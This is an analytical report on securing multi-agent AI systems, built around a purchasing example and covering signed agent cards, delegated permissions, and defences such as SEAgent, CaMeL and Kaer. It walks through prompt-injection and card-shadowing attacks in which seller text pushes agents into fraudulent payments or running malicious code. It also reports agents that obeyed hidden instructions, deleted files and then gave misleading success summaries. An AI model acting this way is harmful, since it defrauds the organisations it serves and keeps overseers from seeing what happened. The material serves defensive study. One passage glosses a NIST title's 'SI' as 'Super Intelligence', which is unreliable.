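An approved list of accounts limits where the company's money can go. It doesn't help the supervisor decide which reports to act on, or the payment agent decide which orders to carry out. Engineers often discuss such decisions as a matter of whether one agent "trusts" another, but that word covers four separate questions:

- Who sent this message?
- Has anyone altered it?
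- May the sender ask for this?
- Does the content serve the user?

A message can lead a company to pay a thief even if it comes from a known sender, arrives unaltered and asks for something the sender is authorised to request.

### What authentication can establish

Engineers have good tools for checking who sent a message and whether anyone changed it. A digital signature is a value the sender computes from the message with a secret key. The recipient checks it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Mutual TLS is an encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates, whereas on an ordinary website only the server does.

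A signature alone does not prevent replay attacks. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) therefore recommends time-stamped signatures, which let the recipient reject old messages.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key signed exactly this content | Who holds the key, and whether the content is true |
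| Mutual TLS | Each end of the connection holds the certificate it presents | What happened to the content before it entered the connection |
| Replay protection | The message is new | Whether a new message is honest |
| Permission check | The sender may ask for this action | Whether the user wants this action |

Servers need to check a sender's permissions as well as its identity, because a known sender may still ask for more than it is allowed. The 2025 A2A Protocol specification required servers to authenticate every request. Version 1.0 also requires an authorisation check on every operation, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from the agent infrastructure project AGNTCY. For example, an agent that asks for a list of tasks should receive only those it may see.

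*A2A Protocol Security*, a guide by the vendor SecureW2, explains that each A2A implementation has to set its own rules for these checks, deciding which agents may use which skills and data. Two systems could both follow the protocol and give the same seller agent very different powers.

These checks don't show whether the content serves the user. If the search agent copies a seller's false bank details into its report, the report still passes every check, as with the false discount, because the search agent did write it. The agent's signature covers the whole message but doesn't show where each sentence came from.

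Besides checks on content, Huang and Habler recommend recording where data comes from and how agents change it. The supervisor's software could use this record to trace the new bank details to a seller's page, and ordinary code could compare them with the company's supplier records.

### Agent cards and registries

Agents with different owners have to find each other before they can exchange messages. Under A2A, they do this through agent cards, which list an agent's provider, skills, address and accepted login methods. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists three ways for a client to get a card: from a standard path on the agent's domain, from a registry of cards, or from the client's own configuration.

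Few companies seem to publish cards at the standard path. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked the web hosts named in a large catalogue of software interfaces. Among the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 providers served a card, or about 0.3 per cent. The count misses cards in private registries and configuration files, so it measures open discovery, not overall use of A2A.

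A false card can do a lot of damage because the client relies on it before any other contact with the agent. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, notes that a substituted card can send calls to another host, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, uses the term "shadowing" for an attack that copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The search agent would see the right company name and skills, but would send its questions about prices to the attacker.

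Signed cards make this harder. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs it. The client converts the card it receives in the same way and checks the signature. According to AG2, this protection stays with the card, while TLS protects only a connection. A client can therefore check a card that has been cached for a month or passed through a registry.

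A valid signature doesn't identify a company. An impostor can make a new key, sign a false card with it and tell clients where to fetch that key. Ghumare advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. The vendor guide *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists what a client needs to settle for that decision, including which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys and how to handle revoked keys. The guide also notes that A2A makes signing optional, so an attacker can remove the signature if the client accepts unsigned cards.

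Registries could help by checking who is behind each card, but not all registry checks do this. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* explains that the company's Agent Registry checks uploaded cards against the A2A specification before indexing them. A careful copy of a real card would pass this check because it has the right form. In the false registration that Sotiropoulos describes under ASI07, other agents accept a cloned descriptor for much the same reason. A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to find out what its registry verifies.

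Huang and Habler propose registries run by a trusted authority that records which organisation operates each server. They also suggest a public log of cards, like the logs that browsers use to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A log would let the real company discover an impostor's card, but would not stop the impostor from publishing it.

For sellers it already knows, the purchasing company can more simply obtain their keys when it signs a contract and configure the search agent to accept only those keys. For new sellers it would still need other evidence of identity, since both the card and any description of the agent's skills come from the seller.

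### Users, devices and applications

The company's staff share one supervisor but have different rights. If the supervisor doesn't attach the user's identity to each task, the payment agent can't distinguish an office assistant's order from a finance director's, and the supervisor would give every user the combined rights of all users.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a similar problem in a smart home where the owner may open the front door but a guest may only leave messages. The researchers combined a harmless request from the owner with a guest's instruction to open the door. The attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to resist injected instructions, because the model received both people's words as a single text.

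Ji and colleagues propose keeping a separate history for each user. They justify this by reasoning about the design and did not test it against malicious users.

Some companies make the problem worse by giving agents their employees' logins. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this breaks accountability, since a log can no longer show whether the person or the agent acted. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, which the company links to the user or system that operates the agent. The payment log could then record that the payment agent acted for a particular assistant, whereas with a shared login the assistant would appear to have made the payment directly.

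Devices need identities too, but an authentic reading can be wrong. If the warehouse scanner signs its reports, the supervisor can tell that a report came from the scanner, but not whether the box was empty. The scanner may also pass text that a seller wrote, such as a product name on a label, to the supervisor. The company could reduce this risk by accepting only an order number and a quantity from the scanner.

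An email application can be genuine even when strangers wrote the emails it displays. Ji and colleagues allow for this by labelling a tool's results separately from its other properties, so a tool from a reliable developer can still return "unfiltered" content.

### Delegation as an intersection

Delegation passes both a task and some authority from one party to another. A safe rule is that the worker agent may do only what the user, the supervisor, the worker and the task all allow. If U, S, W and T are the four sets of permissions, then:

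safe authority = U ∩ S ∩ W ∩ T

The intersection (∩) contains only the permissions that appear in every set. S contains the permissions the supervisor may delegate, which can differ from what it can do itself. For instance, the supervisor in the purchasing system may order payments but holds no bank credentials.

Suppose an office assistant asks for €300 worth of paper from an approved supplier. The assistant may order payments of up to €500. The payment agent holds the company's bank credentials, which also allow larger payments and new payees.

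| Permission | User | Supervisor | Payment agent | Task | Allowed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the quote | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pay an approved supplier up to €500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay an approved supplier more than €500 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Add a supplier's bank account | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read the payment history | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

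Only one permission remains. The payment agent can't read the quote, so the document agent has to read it. The payment agent also can't read the payment history, because buying paper doesn't require it, even though the user, the supervisor and the payment agent itself are normally allowed to.

If the paper cost €900, the assistant couldn't authorise the payment, even though the task required it. A manager with the authority to do so would have to approve it. That approval should cover only that payment and leave the assistant's limit at €500.

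Longer chains follow the same rule. If the payment agent asked another agent to convert currency, the system would include that agent's permissions in the intersection. Each further step can reduce authority but never increase it. Without this rule, agents may combine their rights. Ji and colleagues describe how two Android apps can do this when one reads a user's credentials and passes them to another that has internet access. The document agent and the search agent could leak a company file in the same way.

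Intersecting permissions gives less protection when each permission is broad. For example, a permission to "pay an approved supplier up to €500" would still let a seller raise its price from €300 to €450 after the assistant had agreed to the purchase. The task's permission should name the supplier, the amount and the invoice.

If the supervisor writes a task's permissions after reading a seller's page, text on that page may lead it to allow a larger payment. The user's limit would still apply, but the task's permissions would no longer set a lower one. The company can avoid this by having fixed software set the permissions from the user's request before any agent reads outside text.

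Even then, the missing details may come from an unsafe source. Ji and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the steps from the user's request alone and another processes untrusted text. In their test, a homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL planned the correct steps, but an attacker had tampered with the message, and the agent gave access to the attacker's ID. Similarly, the purchasing system could correctly plan to pay the supplier but take the account number from a false invoice.

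### The confused deputy

The worker becomes a confused deputy when the system applies its full permissions instead of the intersection. In the example, the payment agent could then make larger payments, add bank accounts and read the payment history, none of which the order for paper justifies.

A dishonest seller could exploit this with text on its web page that asks for a new bank account and an advance payment of €8,000. The search agent includes the text in its report, and the supervisor turns it into an order. The payment agent checks that the order came from the supervisor and that its own credentials allow the payment. Both checks pass, so it pays. If software outside the agents enforced the intersection, it would reject the order for two reasons, because the user may neither add an account nor spend €8,000.

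Agents can also create confused deputies by passing on credentials. Sotiropoulos describes a developer's agent that holds a powerful token (data that a program presents to gain access) for GitHub, a service that stores code. During a handover, the token leaks to a less privileged agent that coordinates tasks. An attacker then asks that agent to make a private code repository public, and the inherited token allows it. Sotiropoulos presents this as an illustration of ASI03, not a recorded incident. The example shows why a supervisor should pass on a narrow permission for the task instead of its own credentials.

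### Standards for agent identity

Many companies already have some of the technology they need for this. In its post on agent identity, NIST argues that existing standards provide a starting point and that the main problems, such as shared passwords and overly broad access, are decades old. Some of the standards it names address different parts of the delegation problem:

| Standard | What it adds |
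|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own verifiable identity |
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a program receive limited access without the user's password |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a cryptographic key, so that a stolen copy is not enough |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describe a permission in detail, such as one payment to one supplier |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry information about the original authorisation along a chain of calls |
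| AuthZEN | Gives programs a common way to ask a separate policy service for a decision |

Many developers give agents ordinary API keys because the keys are quick to set up. But anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and it often gives access to a whole service. A payment agent with such a key could not prove that a particular order came from a particular user.

Transaction Tokens come closest to the intersection rule, because NIST describes them as a way to narrow authority as one party delegates to another. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) would let an agent prove selected facts from its card without revealing the rest. Both are still under development and may change or lapse.

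Ghumare explains that in A2A 1.0, an agent that needs more authority can pause its task and ask its client for a credential or a person's approval. If the client is an agent working for someone else, it can pass the request up the chain. The credential should travel through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read it. Approval for one step must not automatically cover later ones.

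NIST's guidance for agents is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper NIST published in February, sets out a possible project. NIST (2026) asked for comments on identification, authorisation, audit records and prompt injection. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), offered a summary of those comments and invited further feedback.

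These standards help a company establish whose authority an agent is using and how far that authority extends. They do not reveal whether a seller's text has influenced an otherwise permitted order. To detect that influence, a system also needs a control that tracks information as it moves between agents.

### An access-control framework in tests

Ji and colleagues built such a control, called SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that individual agents cannot change or waive.

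Their formal model contains sets of users, agents, tools and databases. Agents receive users' requests, tools' results and retrieved documents as input, and act by calling tools or messaging other agents. For each request q, T_q is the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's intent. An agent's action τ is a privilege escalation if it lies outside that set (τ ∉ T_q). The definition includes the details of an action, so the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as opening a door for the wrong person, is also an escalation.

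T_q resembles the task set in the intersection rule, but the definition has no separate term for the user's rights. Read literally, it would not count a guest's own request to open the front door as an escalation, because the guest intends to open the door. SEAgent has to handle such requests by keeping users apart. The definition also relies on an ideal judge of what each request needs, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, so SEAgent can't simply calculate T_q.

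SEAgent uses labels and rules to control which tools agents can run. Developers label each tool by the kind of action it performs, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private or unfiltered. They label agents and databases as trusted or unfiltered. As the agents work, SEAgent records the information flowing between them in a graph. Before a tool runs, it checks the graph against its rules, then blocks the action, allows it or asks the user. One rule blocks sensitive tools whenever an unfiltered agent appears earlier in the chain, however many other agents lie in between.

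This rule stopped a confused deputy attack in the researchers' own case study. A user installs a web-browsing agent from an outside source, and its hidden instructions make it ask a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. Without SEAgent, the lock agent obeys. With SEAgent running, the rule blocks the call because the graph shows a path from the unfiltered browsing agent to the unlocking tool. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks, so this case study is their only evidence for the defence.

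They had more data on indirect prompt injection and on hostile text in databases. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence, one protected by IsolateGPT (an earlier defence that separates tools from one another) and one protected by SEAgent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo are collections of simulated attacks. The ranges cover different kinds of harm.

| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
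|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful actions | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, hostile text in a database | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, overall | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |

Zero is an impressive result, but it depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected before the tests. The researchers also wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind, and SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches.

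The effect on usefulness varied. Ji and colleagues first tested SEAgent without its memory component on a rewritten version of API-Bank, a set of ordinary tool-using tasks. It made more correct tool calls than the undefended agent on tasks with one tool (75 per cent against 70) and with three or more (68 against 63), but fewer on tasks with two (71 against 79). IsolateGPT scored only 37 per cent on tasks with several tools.

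On the original API-Bank, with the memory component switched on, average correctness fell from 72.97 to 68.29 per cent, which the researchers call a modest difference. For two-tool tasks, however, it fell from 74 to 50 per cent, which is probably enough to matter in practice. One- and two-tool tasks also took about three times as long, though the researchers expect the extra time to matter less in longer conversations.

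Ji and colleagues also ran SEAgent on travel and mortgage tasks with several agents, and it met at least as many of the users' overall goals as an undefended system. But they did not enforce the security rules here because the tools were simulated, so the results can't show how many legitimate actions the rules would block when agents work together.

One of SEAgent's rules blocks sensitive actions that follow from unfiltered outside information. In the purchasing system, every purchase starts with a seller's page and ends with a payment, so the rule would block them all. The company could have SEAgent prompt the manager each time, but if the manager chose to "always allow this pattern", SEAgent would permit the same path in future, even for a fraudulent seller. A better exception would check the payment details against the supplier's records, which SEAgent's rules can do in a limited way.

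SEAgent blocked only two harmless tasks in the rewritten API-Bank test. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to save health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then use a page to trigger the same actions.

### Permissions for open-ended tasks

Critics can object that nobody can write precise permissions for a task whose steps are unknown in advance, and companies use agents partly because agents can work out the steps themselves. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that narrow rules need frequent changes as a company adds tools and agents, while broad rules block too much legitimate work.

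Their answer is to write rules that refer to labels instead of individual tools. If the company adds a second payment tool and labels it highly sensitive, the existing rules apply to it immediately. This saves work, but someone still has to choose the right label.

A company can also start an agent with few permissions and let it request more. SpruceID, an identity vendor, recommended in its comments to NIST that these requests go to a person or an authorised agent and be understandable without the surrounding conversation. A manager could then judge a request for a €900 payment without reading everything the agents had written. A2A's pause for authorisation gives agents a standard way to make them.

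Frequent approval requests can lead people to approve actions carelessly, a problem that OWASP describes under T10 and NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy, where a person agrees to a set of actions at the start. This means fewer requests, but the plan has to specify important details, or it will have the same weakness as CaMeL's plan.

Permissions only have to limit the steps that could do serious harm, so the company doesn't have to predict everything an agent will do. The search agent can read any page and compare offers in any order without a detailed rule for each step. The company needs precise permissions for a much shorter list of actions, such as paying money, changing supplier records and sending files outside the company.

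The objection remains strong when the open-ended part of the task is also the dangerous part, as when buying from an unfamiliar seller means adding a new bank account. A rule written in advance can require proof of the seller's identity but can't establish whether that proof is genuine, so someone at the company still has to check it with a source the seller doesn't control.

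## Supervisor agents and the agents they direct

The supervisor in the purchasing system decides which worker does what and which of the workers' reports to act on. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, calls this arrangement hierarchical and contrasts it with meshes, in which peers negotiate directly, and blackboard designs, in which agents work through a store that all of them can read and write. The purchasing system is a hierarchy that also has a blackboard, the memory its four agents share.

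An adversary can mislead or misuse a supervisor from six directions.

| Direction | What passes | What could go wrong in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| In from the user | The request | A dishonest employee asks for a fraud in harmless-looking pieces |
| Down to workers | Tasks and permissions | The payment agent gets an order without the context that would show it to be wrong |
| Up from workers | Results, error messages, progress reports | The search agent passes on a seller's text, and the supervisor follows it |
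| From the list of workers | Names and claimed abilities | A false description draws work to the wrong agent |
| From shared state | Memory, plans, task records | A false note changes next week's plan |
| Out to a person | The summary and the request for approval | The manager approves a payment that the summary misdescribes |

The tasks a supervisor gives its workers carry less context than the user's original request. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured the effect of this when the user is malicious. They gave 100 harmful browser tasks to a single agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and it completed 10 per cent of them. A system with a supervisor and four workers, each limited to one kind of browser action, such as clicking or filling in a form, completed 31 per cent. The supervisor split up the tasks without judging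 whether they were harmful, and each worker saw only a step too small to reveal the harm.

Success on harmless tasks rose from 93 to 98 per cent, so the more dangerous design would have scored better on an ordinary performance test. A newer model, GPT-5.4, completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks however the researchers divided the roles. But better safety training can't make up for facts that a worker agent never receives. The payment agent has no reason to question a €480 order to an approved supplier, even if it is the fifth order an employee has placed to stay under a €500 limit.

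### Why reports from workers matter most

A worker's report gives the supervisor content, such as a price, and information about progress, including whether a step succeeded and what blocked it if it failed. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call the content "data" and the progress information "metadata". The supervisor needs the metadata to recover from problems such as a broken link or a locked file. However, its model receives both as text, and a statement about what blocked the work can easily turn into an instruction about what to do next.

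Suppose a seller's page states that the price list opens only after the buyer has registered a new bank account. The search agent doesn't have to obey the text, and has no tools to do so. It only reports the requirement as an obstacle. But the supervisor is trying to complete the purchase, so it may tell the payment agent to register the account. The payment agent would then receive the seller's demand as an order from the company's own supervisor.

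Triedman and colleagues showed that such attacks worked on the systems of their time. They tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT), covering five ways of coordinating agents in total, on four models from 2024. A user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a web page. The page contained a fake error message that presented running the attacker's program as the fix. The researchers ran each variant ten times.

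The web attack succeeded in an average of 45 to 64 per cent of runs, depending on the method of coordination. Older prompt injections succeeded in 0 or 1 per cent where the researchers tried them. The web attack averages need some caution, because simple means of the published rates for each model are higher, at roughly 67 to 77 per cent for the three AutoGen methods, but the gap between the two kinds of attack is very large on either calculation.

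In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code. It then reported success, and the supervisor, which never received the warnings, ordered it to run the program.

Those rates are out of date, since the models are at least two generations old, but the weakness remains. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested Magentic-One, one of the same AutoGen supervisors, on two versions of GPT-5.6. With no added defence, it blocked only 35 per cent of attacks on one version and 48 per cent on the other. These figures and the earlier ones don't form a trend, because the attacker in *Kaer* controlled a whole worker and not just a web page.

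### Whose report the supervisor follows

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company can rely on other workers to expose a bad report. It gave a supervisor four workers, one with a risky private goal and three that served the user. Its 1,890 tasks were based on 30 dangerous situations, such as a poisoned skill or a web page with hidden instructions. Eight models acted as supervisors under three harnesses (the software that runs agents and carries messages between them), making 16 systems in all. Of the 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid.

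The harness showed the supervisor a label for each worker, and in some tasks this label was false. Depending on the task, it indicated the worker's model, the worker's price tier, or whether the worker belonged to the supervisor's model family.

When another worker contradicted the risky one, the supervisor still took the risky worker's advice or let it carry out the work in 72.0 per cent of cases on average, with a range of 48 to 100 per cent across the 16 systems. The researchers count only 760 runs in which the risky worker kept its authority after being contradicted, so the rates for single systems may be based on few cases. A language model scored the runs, and its agreement with experts on a sample of 96 was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for this measure, where 1 is perfect agreement).

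Labels strongly affected which answers the supervisor obtained. It got the risky worker's answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6 per cent when they were reversed. But in the examples that Mao and colleagues print, the models behind the workers change along with the labels, so the comparison may not completely isolate the labels' effect.

When the supervisor consulted all four workers, a safer answer was available in 84.0 per cent of the tasks where one worker recommended something dangerous, but that answer decided the outcome in only 25.0 per cent. The timing of the supervisor's corrections mattered more than consulting every worker. The risk spread further in 13.4 per cent of tasks when the supervisor corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5 per cent when it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained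 in 96.1 per cent of cases.

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one supervisor model, Minimax-M3. The table gives their scores for harm at the end of the task, where lower is better.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove the labels genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Force a check before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

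The researchers favour hiding the labels, which improved 20 of the 24 scores they tracked, including the supervisor's awareness of risks. But hiding the labels reduced final harm under only one of the three harnesses, and no defence reduced it under all three. Forcing a check raised the time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

Proving the labels genuine made final harm worse everywhere. Proof of identity makes a label more believable, but the label does not show what the worker is trying to do. The purchasing company still needs authentication to keep out impostors, but it should not let the supervisor treat a worker's brand or price as a reason to believe the worker's report or give the worker payment rights.

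### Routes into the supervisor

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared the routes by which hostile text can enter a hierarchy of agents. Their test system used a supervisor and five specialist agents to analyse financial documents. They listed 14 attack routes in four groups and tried 50 attack texts on each, first with written instructions to resist as the only defence, then with four further defences.

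| Where the attack enters | Number of routes | Success with instructions only | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Results from tools | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The supervisor's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Outside text therefore entered most easily through the tools, which mostly belong to workers. The supervisor was the most common target, listed in nine of the 14 routes in the paper's table, though the text gives the number as eight. In the coordination group, an attacker made the supervisor send work to an unsuitable agent, combine a corrupted result with sound ones, or keep a compromised task running.

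These percentages could overstate or understate the risk. Paul and Nandy used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the three for each route. That overstates the risk for a typical system, and newer models may resist attacks better. But the set of attack texts was fixed, while a real attacker can keep adapting to the defences. The paper's overall figure for attacks that survive all four defences is 4.2 per cent, but its table gives about 3.2 per cent when weighted by the number of routes.

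The four defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, filters at each agent's boundary, tool permissions limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication. Signing alone cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31 to 2.8 per cent. Paul and Nandy explain that injected text can't forge a signature. That explains why signing stops forged messages, but one of the attack routes they describe is a compromised worker's own report, which the worker would sign as usual, so a company that adds signatures may not see the same improvement.

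### Is a hierarchy safer than a flat network?

The case for a hierarchy is that it gives the owner one place to check, because every report passes through the supervisor, which can compare it with others and discard it. The survey *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) rates hierarchies as the most resilient structure against compromised agents. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) cites an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which managing agents absorbed their subordinates' errors better than agents in chains or flat groups absorbed each other's.

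The same feature gives an attacker a single target, because workers that take all their orders from the supervisor have no other source to check those orders against. In experiments that vary how agents are arranged, whether a supervisor helps or hurts depends on what goes wrong.

Hagag and colleagues compared agents arranged in a star (a supervisor with workers around it), a chain (each agent passes its output to the next) and a mesh. The figures below are the shares of harmful tasks that each arrangement completed for a malicious user, again with GPT-4o.

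| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Writing code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the worst of the three arrangements for browser tasks and the best for coding and desktop tasks. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to how much of the task each agent could see. In the browser mesh, every agent knew the whole goal and could refuse it. In the coding chain, a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. On desktop tasks, the arrangements' results differed by only a few tasks. The study also left out prompt injection and malicious workers, so it can't show how a dishonest seller would affect a hierarchy.

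*MESA* (2026) comes closer to that case, because its tests corrupted one communication channel at a time. In a customer service task, the attack succeeded about 35 per cent of the time in a chain and 10 per cent in a mesh. When agents debated a question that all of them could read, the average success rate was 7 per cent. In customer service, each agent held different facts, so no other agent could contradict a false one before it reached the supervisor. The purchasing system has the same weakness, since only the search agent reads sellers' pages.

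Results are similar for accidental faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports that when messages between agents were lost or damaged, a flat design still completed 53.0 per cent of tasks, against 3.2 per cent for a hierarchy. The flat design had an extra direct path to the evidence, while the hierarchy had only one path. When the fault affected information that both paths relied on, the flat design's advantage shrank to between 17.5 and 29.4 percentage points.

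The flat design didn't reduce silent failures, the ones nobody notices. In the runs where the researchers could assess detection, it failed 32.1 per cent of the time, and 51.6 per cent of those failures were silent. The hierarchy failed 94.7 per cent of the time, and 18.1 per cent of its failures were silent. Under each design, therefore, about 17 per cent of these runs failed silently.

None of this supports a general ranking. In these experiments, independent evidence or a full view of the task protects a system, and an owner can add either to a hierarchy. For example, the purchasing company could keep its supervisor but send approved bank details directly from the supplier records to the payment software.

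### Fixing the plan before reading

A more thorough remedy prevents workers' reports from changing the plan at all. CaMeL, which Ji and colleagues misled with a false door ID, is the best-known design of this kind. It separates control flow (which actions run, and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass between them). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts, which would handle the office assistant's order for paper like this:

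1. A privileged model reads only the assistant's request. It writes a program that gets a quote, compares the total with the assistant's limit, looks up the supplier's account and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a price from the seller's page, a quarantined model extracts it. This model reads untrusted text but has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

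An instruction on the seller's page to add a new bank account can no longer take effect, because the program contains no step that adds an account and the model that wrote the program never receives the page.

The seller can still supply false values, such as the account number on an invoice. The policies in the fourth step are meant to catch these. For example, a policy could require that any account number come from the supplier records. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts such rules with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which functions a program can use. A sandbox that permits email can't stop an agent from emailing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can block the email because of where the data came from. The paper also warns that CaMeL writes its programs in a subset of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove strong guarantees about information flow in advance.

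*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo's simulated attacks, with comparable task performance. The AgentDojo tasks suit CaMeL well. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's plans for these tasks averaged about five tool calls and four branches (points where the program chooses between alternatives).

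Foerster and colleagues then applied the design to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it expects. Plans grew to about 41 tool calls, 40 branches and 213 lines of code. The protected system kept up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28 per cent with a single attempt.

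It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Fides, a related design that consults the planner again at every step but hides the untrusted results from it, used 29.6 times as many.

An attacker can also exploit the branches. In "branch steering", hostile content makes the quarantined model give a false answer, which sends the program down a path that the planner wrote for another situation. Foerster and colleagues disguised advertisements as cookie notices, and the agent clicked on them because its plan included dismissing such notices. Checks by a second model did not reliably prevent this. In the purchasing system, a plan might include the rule "if the seller offers a discount for paying in advance, pay in advance". A dishonest seller could then trigger advance payment just by advertising a discount.

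*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that developers have so far applied such designs mainly to agents with a small set of actions whose effects are known. Paying invoices fits that description but browsing unfamiliar websites doesn't, so the company could fix the plan for payments in advance and let the search agent browse without a fixed plan, as long as it returns no free text.

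### Changing the plan safely

Fixed plans break when a step fails for a reason nobody foresaw. Kaer, a system by Mallick and colleagues, lets the supervisor revise its plan without reading the failed worker's explanation. The worker picks a reason for the failure from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "endpoint access denied". The planner receives only that choice, the user's task and other trusted records.

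The planner can then repair the plan using seven operations, such as repeating a step, giving it to another worker or inserting a new step. Ordinary software checks that every step in the repaired plan uses only capabilities that its worker offers and the task allows, in line with the delegation rule, and that each worker's output goes only to approved recipients. If the search agent can't open a price list, it can report that the site refused access, but it can't suggest using a new bank account.

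Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that need a change of plan, using 14 goals for an attacker who controls the file-reading worker. They compared it with ControlValve, an earlier defence that sets which agents the supervisor may call, and in what order, before the work starts.

| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra | Harmless tasks completed, Sol | Harmless tasks completed, Terra |
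|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |

Kaer did better on both counts, but it still left about a third of the harmless tasks unfinished, and its designers also wrote the benchmark. Most of the successful attacks avoided replanning by having the worker report success and return a bad result, which Kaer by default passes on without checking it. In a further comparison, adding a language model to check results raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87 to 96.8 per cent. That check again exposes a model to untrusted text, so its protection is probabilistic, unlike that of the fixed list of reasons.

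### The person at the top

Kaer asks the user before it gives a worker any capability outside the task's original policy. This sensible safeguard still lets a malicious worker influence what the user has to decide, because the worker can report that it lacks a capability and the planner may then request it. Kaer limits the damage by capping the number of repairs and not repeating a refused request for the same failure. A system without such limits could keep asking until the user agreed.

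Approval fatigue, which OWASP lists as T10, can occur without an attacker. If the manager's 400 requests arrive over four hours, the manager has an average of 36 seconds for each. An attacker can wait for a busy period like this or create one by triggering many small orders. The experiments above tested agents, not the people approving their requests, so they can't show how many requests a person can handle before the checks become careless. The company would have to measure this itself, for instance by adding harmless test requests that contain obvious errors to the queue and counting how many the manager catches.

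Fixed rules can reduce the number of requests sent to the manager. They can allow a payment that matches an order, a delivery and an approved account, and reject one that exceeds the employee's limit. The manager then handles the cases that need judgement, such as a new supplier. The requests have to come before the action, because Mao and colleagues' systems rarely recovered from harm once it was done.

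Even a rested manager can approve the wrong thing if the supervisor describes it wrongly. Mao and colleagues describe a worker that followed an instruction hidden in a web page and deleted a file. The part of the final answer they quote mentions only Python programming practices. In another of their cases, a skill meant to free some disk space deleted every cache directory, and the task still ended as a success. The Crew AI supervisor that received a report of success without the coding agent's warning would also have had nothing alarming to pass on.

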